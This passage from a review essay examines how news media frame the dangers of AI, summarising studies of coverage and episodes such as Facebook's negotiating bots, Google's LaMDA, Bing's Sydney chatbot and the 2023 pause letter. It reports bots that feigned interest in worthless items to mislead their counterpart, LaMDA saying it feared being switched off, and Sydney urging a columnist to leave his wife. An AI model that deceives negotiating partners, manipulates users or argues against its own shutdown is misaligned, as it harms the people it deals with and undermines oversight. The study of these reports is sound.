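| Unspecified or broad | 26 | 32 | 56 | 61 |
| Danger to humanity, extinction | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Jobs | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
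| Specific reported cases | 6 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| All sentences with AI as the source | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to worries about fraud, since ChatGPT made it easier to write convincing scam emails and to cheat in exams. But in their own counts, unspecified dangers account for more of the increase. Crime and cheating made up 8 of the computer scientist's 58 additional sentences and 12 of the social scientist's 73, while unspecified dangers made up 30 and 29. Sentences about extinction also became more common, but their share of all the sentences that presented AI as the danger fell from about a third to about a quarter.

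None of these codes records whether the machine was conscious, hostile or badly instructed. "AI could wipe out humanity" goes in the second row whatever the reason. Only the code for dangers that appear in a story or in a chatbot's output might have identified science fiction, but it doesn't help here because the computer scientist used it 16 times for the earlier sentences and once for the later ones, while the social scientist never used it.

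The growth in vague dangers may be partly due to coding the coverage sentence by sentence. For example, an article might say, "Experts warned of the dangers of AI. They fear it could pursue a goal that nobody intended." The coders would label the first sentence unspecified. They would not see the second, because it refers to AI only as "it". An article that explained misalignment clearly could therefore add to the count of unspecified dangers.

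The percentages also describe only sentences that already contained a word related to danger, so they don't mean that 64 per cent of AI coverage was about danger. The researchers can't attribute the change to ChatGPT alone, and they say that they have not established causality. The second half-year also included the open letters of spring 2023, in which AI researchers and executives called for a pause in development and warned of extinction.

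### Person-like language

After ChatGPT's launch, a smaller share of the sentences about AI gave it a humanlike role, such as thinker or speaker. Ryazanov and colleagues counted the sentences in which a program had assigned AI itself such a role. The number rose from 190 before the launch to 1,011 after it, but the share fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent. The count leaves out other kinds of anthropomorphic language, such as calling a chatbot "she".

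Much of the fall comes from a run of stories in the summer of 2022, when new image generators inspired the cliché "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50", usually about a celebrity. The coders found this pattern in 42 or 48 of the 190 earlier sentences, depending on the coder, and in only 11 or 17 of the 200 later ones. Without those sentences, the fall is about a third as large, from roughly 2.5 to 2.2 per cent. Sentences in which AI communicates became more common in the coded sample, as expected after reporters began asking a chatbot for quotes.

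Sentences that described AI as having emotions or acting emotionally come closest to the malice frame. The computer scientist counted 12 before the launch and 21 after it, while the social scientist counted 7 and then 2. They agreed on only about 60% of all the sentences that described AI as person-like, which the researchers attributed to the two coders' different training. The counts therefore can't show whether reporters wrote more or less about AI with emotions after the launch.

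The earlier half-year was also an odd baseline. In June 2022 the *Washington Post* ran opinion pieces on whether a Google chatbot might be sentient, one of them headed "If Google's AI is truly alive — now what?" Popular sites may have been discussing machine consciousness more than usual that summer.

Artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person, came up in about 1.9 per cent of articles both before the launch (15 articles) and after it (100 articles). Some writers extend the term to conscious machines and others to machines far cleverer than people, so the steady share is weak evidence about causes too.

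### Extinction in one article out of fourteen

Two studies by the same team cover a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They show how much space the press gave to different dangers over the whole period, but they don't compare the years before and after ChatGPT. The studies are not independent of each other, since both use the same news database and largely the same search terms.

The larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used English-language articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported harms and summarised each harm in a sentence, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, starting from an existing list of risks and adding categories for harms it didn't cover. GPT-4o then sorted the rest.

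Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive people, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, such as bias and invasions of privacy, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent; of the six categories reported, only environmental risks appeared less often. An article could count in more than one category. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press cared more about harms people could already see than about warnings from public figures. They cite earlier work, including Gilardi and colleagues' *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (2024), that found little evidence of the press giving in to doomsday talk.

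The existential figure is only approximate. In the test against the hand-sorted summaries, GPT-4o found 95 per cent of the existential ones, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories. The published instructions also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, almost word for word the definition of ethical risks, which looks like a copying mistake. The model probably relied on the category's name instead.

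The codebook defines existential risk in the usual way, but the researchers' examples also include loss of control leading to war, and AI that works against human interests. A misaligned goal therefore counts as an existential risk if it threatens humanity, but as a safety risk if it only puts two van drivers in hospital. Safety risks cover danger to life from "the malfunction or misuse" of AI, so all four versions of the parcel-depot story could fall into this category.

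Safety risks fall under a wider category, system and operational risks, which contains 6,766 summaries, about four times as many as the existential category. The researchers left this wider category out of the published shares of articles because GPT-4o had found only about half of the test cases. Any reporting on badly chosen goals that did ordinary damage would mostly be in the omitted category. No category covers conscious AI. The one with the closest name, "humanness risks", is about people losing their creativity and warmth.

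### The same box for clumsy, rogue and sentient machines

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used seven domains of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. As in the larger study, GPT-4o did most of the sorting, but this time it matched the researchers' labels much better, based on a test of 300 summaries.

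The domain "malicious actors and misuse", which covers propaganda, surveillance, cyber-attacks, weapons and fraud, corresponds fairly closely to the misuse frame. It appeared in 31 per cent (United States) to 39 per cent (Australia) of the articles that reported harms, and was the most common domain in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. Misuse was clearly a regular part of the news by then.

Misaligned goals fall under the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles. The repository has a subcategory for AI that pursues goals that conflict with human ones, but the same domain also covers systems that don't work well, systems that nobody can explain, and the welfare and rights of AI that might be sentient. The last of these concerns harm that people might do to a machine, the reverse of the sentience frame. GPT-4o worked from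 the subcategory definitions, but Allaham and colleagues published results only for the seven domains, so their figures don't show how many articles were about misaligned goals.

Their examples show that equal totals for left- and right-biased outlets would have hidden opposite concerns. In this domain, left-biased American outlets wrote about weak systems, such as a ChatGPT with guardrails that users could easily break, while right-biased outlets wrote about dangerous capabilities, loss of control and the annihilation of humankind.

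The table shows how the definitions in these studies would classify four kinds of story. In the first two rows, the category depends on the harm, regardless of the machine's motive.

| Story | Ryazanov and colleagues | Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Allaham and colleagues, six countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious, hostile or misaligned AI threatens humanity | Existential risks | Existential risks | AI system safety |
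| The same AI injures two drivers | Specific reported cases | System and operational risks | AI system safety |
| An AI may be conscious but harms nobody | No danger code | No category | AI system safety |
| Swindlers use AI to impersonate a relative | Crime and cheating | Societal risks | Malicious actors and misuse |

### Misuse by whom?

Allaham and colleagues sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43.1 per cent of the articles from right-biased outlets and 36.2 per cent of those from left-biased ones, the highest shares of any group. The two groups differed on who was misusing AI. Right-biased outlets wrote about a government that wanted to "make AI woke" and chatbots that favoured left-wing newspapers, while left-biased outlets wrote about AI that spread far-right propaganda and baseless claims of voter fraud. Very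 few articles dealt with chatbots advising terrorists on biological weapons.

On the right, this was partly an argument about censorship and bias, framed as misuse. The right-biased group has only about 460 articles, more than half of them from two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to accuse the media of liberal bias, so it was likely to find political manipulation in chatbots. Right-leaning outlets with a larger audience might have produced a different figure.

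In the 27-country study, right-biased outlets were also somewhat more likely to mention existential risks, which appeared in 9.1 per cent of their articles compared with 6.8 per cent for left-biased outlets. The share was 23.1 per cent among right-biased outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the study included very few articles from them.

### Cautious papers and alarmed websites

Vicsek and colleagues describe the coverage in three elite American newspapers as cautious, whereas Ryazanov and colleagues found that popular sites shifted towards alarm. The dates of the articles offer a simpler explanation for this difference than the type of outlet. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles up to 2024, but the 208 they read closely appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

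In that year 46 per cent of the articles stressed benefits and 37 per cent stressed costs. The caution was mostly doubt about whether AI worked, since more than half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Only 9 per cent came under "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared. One of the *Washington Post* pieces on the Google chatbot included the worry that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but such passages were rare.

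Popular outlets were not especially alarmed before the launch either. In the earlier half-year, the coders found that the 18 sites presented AI as a remedy for danger almost as often as a source of it. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied quality papers and tabloids in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022 for *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. Stories of progress and economic consequences dominated, and most took a favourable view. Their codebook separates deliberate misuse from an "apocalyptic" position, but that position combines the downfall of humanity, loss of control and a takeover by machines.

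The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in three elite newspapers, the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, from June 2020 to September 2023. All three commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães and Smit argue that by presenting AI's arrival as inevitable and its course as uncertain, reporters served the interests of large technology companies even in critical stories. Reporters could present AI as inevitable whether they attributed its danger to sentience, malice, misalignment or misuse.

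How alarming coverage looks also depends on whether researchers count articles or sentences. Suppose a site publishes nine articles about new products and one about experts' fears. A researcher who labels whole articles will find that one in ten is negative. One who labels only sentences with words like "risk" and "warn" will take most of them from the article about fears, and may find that AI is the threat in two-thirds of them. Vicsek and colleagues labeled whole articles, while the coders for Ryazanov and colleagues labeled sentences with such words.

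*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used software to score the tone of 24,827 full English-language articles about generative AI, published from January 2018 to November 2023. The software classed 66 per cent as neutral and 28 per cent as positive, which leaves about 6 per cent negative. It was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some news articles. The sample also includes press releases. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute corporate announcements, supplied nearly two-fifths of the articles in the group of local and specialised American outlets, which had the most positive tone. National American newspapers had the least positive tone.

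Xian and colleagues put risks, ethics and government policy into a single topic, "regulation and security", which made up 16 per cent of the articles and often had a neutral or negative tone. The topic could include both a report on a phishing scam and one on a European law, so even the most negative part of the sample doesn't show what reporters thought made AI dangerous.

Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (2023), analysed 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues say the study identified an effort to demystify AI, and Allaham and colleagues say it found no strong polarisation between left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers. Headlines may differ from the articles below them, and since these all date from after ChatGPT's launch, they can't show whether editors had become more alarmed.

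Researchers could test the contrast between elite and popular outlets by applying the same categories to both, before and after November 2022. Allaham and colleagues' six-country sample already includes the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* alongside CNN and the *Times of India*, with articles from before and after the launch, but they compared outlets by country and politics, not by date or readership.

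## How often do news stories describe AI as having a mind?

Hardly any of the counts described so far have a category for conscious machines, so they can't show how often reporters used the sentience frame. Researchers who study wording come closer but measure something broader. A reporter could use mental language about the program in the parcel-depot story in several ways. "The program thinks the roads are clear" applies a mental verb to software, much as drivers say that a satnav "wants" them to turn left. "One dispatcher believes the program is conscious" reports a person's opinion and mentions no danger. Only "The program became conscious and locked the dispatchers out" uses the sentience frame, because it makes consciousness the cause of the harm.

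Researchers have mostly counted sentences of the first kind. The best evidence for the other two comes from a few famous episodes, where readers can compare the headlines with what happened.

### Needs, learns, knows

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, and two colleagues found that news stories do not commonly use mental verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands" with "AI" or "ChatGPT". They searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. "It's the exact opposite of what I was expecting," Aune told Draisey (2026) in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*.

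Many of the pairings the researchers did find did not imply that AI has a mind. "AI needs more electricity" no more implies feeling than "the garden needs rain" does. "Learns" is harder to judge, because engineers use it as a technical term but a lay reader may picture a pupil. Mackiewicz therefore describes humanising language as a spectrum and thinks strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake.

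The search misses some relevant sentences because reporters often call an AI program something other than "AI" or "ChatGPT". Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language in the Reporting*, quote an online news story in which a person asked a program whether it was a robot. The reporter wrote that "the system lied". That sentence describes the program as intending to deceive, but a search for the two names would not find it.

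Shardlow and colleagues avoided the problem by having people read the articles. They collected 49 articles about AI from BBC News, the *New York Times* and the technology site The Register in May and June 2023, and picked out the 756 sentences that made a claim. Two students labelled each article, and an academic settled the final labels. The labels were plain language ("we trained the model"), ambiguous language ("the model learnt") and explicitly human language ("the model understands"). The team didn't calculate how closely the students agreed, because they regarded the judgement as subjective.

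Explicitly human language appeared in 7.3 per cent of the claims and ambiguous language in another 17.2 per cent. The shares are much higher when counted by article. Of the 49 articles, 43 contained at least one ambiguous or explicit sentence, and 23, nearly half, contained an explicit one. An average article had about fifteen claims, so even occasional use of such language would turn up in many articles.

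### He, she or it

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated the judgement by using English pronouns. English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". The researchers took a sentence about a piece of technology, blanked out its name, and had a language model estimate which words would best fill the gap. The score for the sentence is

*A* = ln(*P*ₕ / *P*ₙ),

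where *P*ₕ is the total probability of the human pronouns and *P*ₙ that of the non-human ones. Zero means that both are equally likely. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the sentence is "The ___ struggles with icy roads", and that the model gives the human pronouns 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10. The score is ln 3, or about 1.1. For "Engineers tested the ___ on last year's deliveries", the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.27, which gives about −3.3. That is close to the average of −3.28 in a random sample of the sentences that Cheng and colleagues checked by hand, so a typical sentence about technology doesn't sound at all like one about a person.

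To check the scores, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing how they had scored, and agreed with a kappa of 0.87. Sentences they judged person-like were significantly more likely to score above average.

The team then scored 13,719 news headlines, with their opening lines, from stories that cited computer science or statistics papers published since 2007. The headlines scored higher on average than the abstracts of research papers. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool", while "develop", "use" and "build" were typical of low-scoring ones. Scores for the abstracts rose over the years, but the researchers found no statistically significant rise in scores for the headlines.

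That last result is weak evidence against the idea that journalists increasingly described AI as a person. The sample contains only about 3,000 mentions of technology from the news, compared with about 950,000 from the larger set of abstracts, so a modest rise would have been hard to detect. The main list of technologies includes words such as "algorithm", "system" and "model", but not "AI". The headlines also come only from stories that cite research papers, which leaves out most reporting on companies, politics and fictional robots.

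A sentence can also score high even if its writer doesn't believe that machines have minds. One of the high-scoring news sentences that Cheng and colleagues print begins, "Large language models don't actually think", which has the grammar of a sentence about a person. Shardlow and colleagues compared the scores with their own hand labels for research abstracts and found a correlation of only 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match.

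Researchers may be more to blame for this habit than reporters. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied a modified version of the score to more recent papers, counting an abstract if at least one sentence was more likely to suit a person than a thing. The share of abstracts counted rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. For writing about language models in health care, *AI as We Describe It* (2025) places news between research publicity, which had the lowest scores, and TikTok and Reddit, where scores varied most. One post that described AI in especially human terms was about a man who "fell in love with and married his AI bot".

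### One article in a hundred, or one in eleven

Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) made the largest count of mental language in the news, in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. Of these, 1,631 were mainly about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A program found 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject, and people labelled them.

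Of the 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5 per cent) described the model as an agent that did things, and 144 (8.8 per cent) also gave it mental abilities such as thinking or knowing. Those 144 articles make up 0.8 per cent of the whole collection. The coders found no sentences that gave a model feelings or emotions, the part of a mind that matters most to the sentience frame.

| Study | News examined | What counted | Result |
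|---|---|---|---|
| Mackiewicz and Aune | News from 20 countries | A mental verb used with "AI" or "ChatGPT" | Uncommon |
| Cheng and colleagues | 13,719 headlines with opening lines | A sentence in which a human pronoun would fit | Higher than in research abstracts; no significant rise |
| Shardlow and colleagues | 49 articles, 2023 | A claim that describes AI in human terms | 24.5% of claims, 7.3% explicitly |
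| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 18,032 articles, 2022–2024 | A language model as the subject of mental language | 8.8% of articles on language models, 0.8% of all |

The last two results differ mainly because of their definitions. Shardlow and colleagues counted "writes" and "says" as explicitly human, whereas Nguyen and Wischnewski counted only words about thought as mental. Ryazanov and colleagues used a third definition and found that the popular news sites they studied gave AI a humanlike role in a smaller share of sentences after ChatGPT's launch. None of the studies suggests that reporters usually wrote about AI as a thinking being.

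Nguyen and Wischnewski found that articles with mental language were over-represented in the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, but they found no significant difference between regions. Some reporters used mental language when repeating a company's boasts and others used it as shorthand, while critics called chatbots "bullshitters", an insult that assumes the chatbot is a kind of person. Only about 6 per cent of the sentences explicitly denied that the model was an agent.

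Cheng and colleagues object to person-like language because they think it feeds worries about what AI might one day do and distracts people from the harm it already does. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, suspect instead that concern about one risk may amplify concern about others. Neither team tested this. Shardlow and colleagues mention an experiment by Inie and colleagues in which person-like wording alone didn't change how much people trusted a system.

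### A tool or a coworker?

Anthis and colleagues examined how people argue about what AI is. They gathered 371,312 English-language newspaper articles, published from January 2018 to June 2024, and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. Their search terms included "artificial sentience", "machine consciousness", "chatbot" and "robot". From each article they kept only the text within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words.

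A program then grouped words that writers used in similar contexts, and the researchers named the groups. They call the groups frames, but a group of related words is closer to a topic, because it doesn't include a cause or a remedy. The label can also suggest more than the words support:

| Label | Source | Words closest to the centre of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | Newspapers | lifelike, humanlike, avatar, Klara, boyfriend |
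| Dystopia | Newspapers | dystopian future, science fiction, sci-fi, dystopian |
| X-risk Campaigns | Newspapers | campaign to stop, our everyday, doomsday, originally appeared, autonomous weapons |
| Existential Risk | Twitter | take over, destroy, utopia, singularity, wipe out |
| Tech Leaders | Twitter | Zuckerberg, Andrew Yang, sentience, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg |

None of the newspaper topics that Anthis and colleagues list is about consciousness, although their search was designed to catch it. Part of the Humanlikeness topic may be book reviews, because the "Klara" in it is probably the robot who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The newspaper topic named after existential risk contains "autonomous weapons", which people build on purpose, and "campaign to stop", which probably refers to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On Twitter, "sentience" was grouped with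 the names of technology bosses and a politician, perhaps because tweets about it so often quoted or answered them.

They also charted how common 36 of the topics were over time, but only for Twitter, so the chart can't show whether newspapers wrote more about humanlike machines, dystopia or extinction after ChatGPT appeared.

The researchers also held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 44 people who worked in AI. They found the interviewees through the attendance lists of online events, and more than three-quarters were men, so this is a sample of engaged professionals and not of the public. The interviewees mainly disagreed about whether AI is more like a tool or a coworker. A software engineer they call Sergio thought the "coworker thing" was mostly "a marketing ploy". Another, called Raymond, said some people were "absolutely convinced that it's sentient" and offered "early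 proto-entity" as his own description. Several others were unsure. Anthis and colleagues conclude that people reduce a complicated subject to this single scale from tool to coworker. A sentence describing AI as a helpful coworker can therefore fall at the same end as one describing it as sentient, though the two have very different implications for danger.

### Facebook's secret language

In June 2017 Facebook published research on chatbots that negotiated how to divide a set of objects. Each bot scored points for what it obtained, and if the two failed to agree, both scored nothing. According to the company's blog post *Deal or no deal*, some bots pretended to want a worthless item so that they could give it up later as a "compromise". Nobody had programmed this tactic, which the bots discovered while optimizing for higher scores.

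The first reports on Facebook's negotiating bots were calm. AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), published on 14 June, described the bots' feigned interest as "sneaky" without further comment. Alarmed reports came six weeks later, about how the bots' English had decayed into phrases such as "you i i i everything else" when two of them practised on each other. The bots earned points based on the deal they reached, and gained nothing by keeping to ordinary English.

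BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own* traces how the story changed as it spread. A design magazine printed some of the bots' garbled exchange on 14 July. On 29 July the website Inquisitr and others reused it in a story that compared the bots to Skynet. Tech Times published its own version the next day, which an Indian news agency distributed to newspapers across India. The *International Business Times* asked whether humans had created Frankenstein, and *Forbes* called the language a "creepy preview of our potential future". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) quotes the *Sun*, which asked "Are machines taking over?", and an Australian television channel that declared an "artificial intelligence emergency".

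The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking to each* (2017) opened by saying that the company had "abandoned an experiment" and that the people who "supposedly look after them" found the bots' English mysterious. In fact, the researchers had reprogrammed the bots and carried on, as Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) explains. It adds that the bots were part of a research project, that no Facebook user had ever interacted with them, and that other bots had invented languages before.

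These headlines suggest a revolt by evoking Skynet, Frankenstein and a machine that its keepers can't understand and have to switch off, but none of them mentions consciousness. Fast and Horvitz's "loss of control" code, which had Skynet as its example, would have covered them. The real events fit the misalignment frame, though they were harmless. The engineers scored the bots on the deal but not on their language, so the language drifted, just as the depot program ignored the drivers. The bots also pretended to be interested in worthless items, which was arguably more troubling because it misled the other side, but it frightened hardly anyone.

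Neither BOOM nor Newslaundry counted articles, so the share of outlets that ran the alarming version is unknown. Four years later, *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (Sorokopud, 2021) was still correcting social media posts that repeated it, often with pictures of scary-looking robots.

### An engineer's belief and a chatbot's wish

The Blake Lemoine story is a clearer example of news coverage reporting somebody's belief. Lemoine, a Google engineer, tested the company's conversational language model, LaMDA, and came to think it was sentient. The *Washington Post* published his claim on 11 June 2022 under the headline "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". Google said the evidence did not support him, put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality, and dismissed him in July.

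The headline attributes the idea to Lemoine, whose argument was about harm to LaMDA and had little to do with danger to people. In the transcript he released, LaMDA said it had a deep fear of being switched off. In the Terminator films, Skynet goes to war with humanity when people try to switch it off, but Lemoine drew the moral conclusion that Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

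Some commentators turned the claim into a warning. One *Post* opinion piece from that June comes close to a sentience frame, because it moves from the idea that a machine may be alive to the idea that people can't govern it. But the writer would still need to explain what a conscious LaMDA would want and how a program that only produced text could get it.

The next episode mixed the categories more thoroughly. In February 2023 Microsoft let testers use a new chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for about two hours and asked it to describe its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. It responded with fantasies of hacking and spreading misinformation, told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript under a headline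 that included the words "I Want to Be Alive".

Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient, but he feared that such programs would learn to influence people and might persuade some of them to do destructive things. A researcher who coded only the headline would probably choose the sentience frame, although Roose rejects it in the column. The chatbot's threats fit the malice frame, except that Roose had asked for them. Microsoft treated the behavior as a fault in the product, blamed long conversations for confusing the program, and limited their length.

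Counts of language could also miss episodes like this one. Nguyen and Wischnewski found no sentences that attributed emotions to a language model, though their sample includes articles from 2023. Their program looked for sentences with the model as the subject. The subject of "I want to be alive" is "I", so a quotation from the model would probably not count, however prominently an editor displayed it.

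### Consciousness as a moral question

By 2025 the possibility of conscious AI had become a regular subject of serious reporting, but reporters mostly asked what people might owe such a machine. That April, the AI company Anthropic announced research on "model welfare", the question of whether its systems could have interests that deserve moral concern. The *New York Times* covered the subject under the headline "If A.I. Systems Become Conscious, Should They Have Rights?" In August, Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models had such interests, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they did.

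In the same month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, published an essay about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness without being conscious. He expected that companies could soon build one, and that many people would then believe it suffers and campaign for its rights, at the expense of human concerns. He called the study of AI welfare premature and dangerous, and argued that companies should avoid building AI that presents itself as a person.

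Suleyman uses the vocabulary of a sentience frame, so a program that searched for danger words near "AI" and "consciousness" would probably flag his argument. TechCrunch's headline was "Microsoft AI chief says it's 'dangerous' to study AI consciousness", where "dangerous" describes the research. In Suleyman's account, the harm comes from people believing that a machine is conscious when it is not, since the campaigners would have a point if it really could suffer.

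Journalists and the public use the term "AI psychosis" for mental health crises linked to heavy chatbot use. Anthis and colleagues note that health professionals have criticised this use of a clinical diagnosis. The term describes users' beliefs and mental health, but a search for mental language about AI could easily pick up these stories.

The moral question can still lead to a warning. Raymond, the interviewee who called AI an "early proto-entity", mocked the idea of inventing something smarter and more powerful than people and then enslaving it. Given how badly human slavery had gone, he expected conflict. Consciousness matters to this argument because a being that can resent mistreatment has a reason to fight back. The argument therefore connects sentience to danger through malice, a step missing from the sentience frame.

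But Raymond also argued that a machine without a will of its own was dangerous because an "evil and creative" person could use it to cause enormous destruction. He wanted a machine smart enough to refuse. On that view, giving AI something like a mind would protect people from misuse.

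## How did misaligned goals become news?

Russell's fear of a machine with a badly chosen goal, unlike Raymond's fear of an enslaved machine, doesn't require a machine that can resent its treatment. Journalists have been able to report Russell's concern since at least 2014. The easiest way to follow their coverage is to take a few famous episodes and compare what scientists wrote or said with what newspapers and broadcasters then told the public. These episodes illustrate how a warning about goals can change between the source and the headline, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often that happened.

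### Revolts, demons and bombs

In February 2009 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of researchers at Asilomar, California, to discuss the long-term dangers of their work. Horvitz later co-wrote the thirty-year study of the *New York Times*. In their report, the panel's members doubted that machines would suddenly surpass human intelligence, or that people would lose control of them on a large scale, but they wanted more research on how complex systems behave, to make unexpected behaviour less common.

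The *New York Times* covered the meeting that July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The article itself was closer to the panel's view. It reported that the scientists had mostly discounted superintelligent machines and were more worried about autonomous weapons and criminals who might exploit AI, which is largely the misuse frame. A week later the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Scientists fear a revolt by killer robots". That headline belongs to the malice frame because a revolt implies hostile intent, but the panel had not feared a revolt.

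For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at the University of Nottingham, searched the Nexis news database in June 2023 for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 English-language articles published since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, and surveyed the roughly 200 that appeared in British newspapers. Her quotations are more useful here than her totals, because "existential risk" describes the size of the harm and not its cause. The totals include stories that blamed the danger on anything at all, and leave out killer-robot stories that didn't use the phrase.

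She found that some tabloids described Cambridge's new centre for existential risk in 2012 as a centre for "Terminator studies", though AI was only one of the four threats it planned to examine. Scientists sometimes referred to films as well. In May 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They tied the warning to the release of *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist uploads his mind to a computer, so their argument about control reached readers alongside a story about a conscious machine.

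That December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He explained that it would keep redesigning itself, and that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow. He attributed neither hatred nor consciousness to the machine, but he didn't mention its goals either, so reporters who quoted him accurately could tell readers that people would lose to it but not why it would harm them. Hawking gave a reason in October 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence" and that a superintelligent machine would be very good at achieving goals that might not match people's own. This gave journalists a short statement of the misalignment frame to quote. Nerlich's survey includes the "end of the human race" quotation among the warnings of 2015, but mentions the remark about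 competence, which she dates to 2017, only under 2020.

The image in Elon Musk's best-known warning suggested malice rather than misaligned goals. In October 2014 he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control it. His point was about overconfidence, which applies to any kind of loss of control. But a demon is malicious by definition, and the image lasted longer than his point did. Nerlich found the *Financial Times* still using it in 2017, when its columnist marvelled at how well "the demon" played the board game Go, though the program had been given only the rules of Go and no other aim.

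Musk also called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the argument about goals at length, compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. These comparisons are less misleading than the demon, since nobody thinks a bomb is malicious, but they explain less because a bomb has no goals. Even Nerlich describes Bostrom's book as speculating about the emergence of sentience, although its main argument doesn't depend on sentience.

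In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities, which said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". CNET, a technology site, opened its report by telling readers that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. The report turned the letter's concern about misalignment into a story about a malicious machine.

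Better explanations were in print. That same month the *Guardian* quoted the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who thought that "dumb-smart" programs could become an existential risk if people used them on a large enough scale. He said a system need not be self-aware at all to cause havoc, and gave the Ebola virus and HIV as examples. Nerlich calls Shadbolt a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist discussion.

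### Four frames in one newspaper article

The Future of Life Institute, whose list of myths criticises journalists for writing about conscious and evil robots, also published the pause letter of March 2023. The letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Its reasons included propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control and "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Reporters who then wrote about minds were using the letter's own word.

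The *Daily Mail* asked a week later whether AI could destroy humanity. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, examined that article closely. It contains all four explanations of the danger:

| Frame | What the *Daily Mail* article contained |
|---|---|
| Sentience | A headline saying that some computers "appear to have minds of their own"; speculation that AI might become self-aware |
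| Malice | The question whether people are creating a monster that "will enslave rather than serve us" |
| Misalignment | The paper-clip machine, as an example of how AI might reason its way to harming people |
| Misuse | Weapons of mass destruction; China as an example of how not to use AI |

A coder who could give the article only one label would miss three of the four themes. A coder who could give it several would record a mention of misalignment, but the count would not show that the paper clip example competed with a monster for readers' attention.

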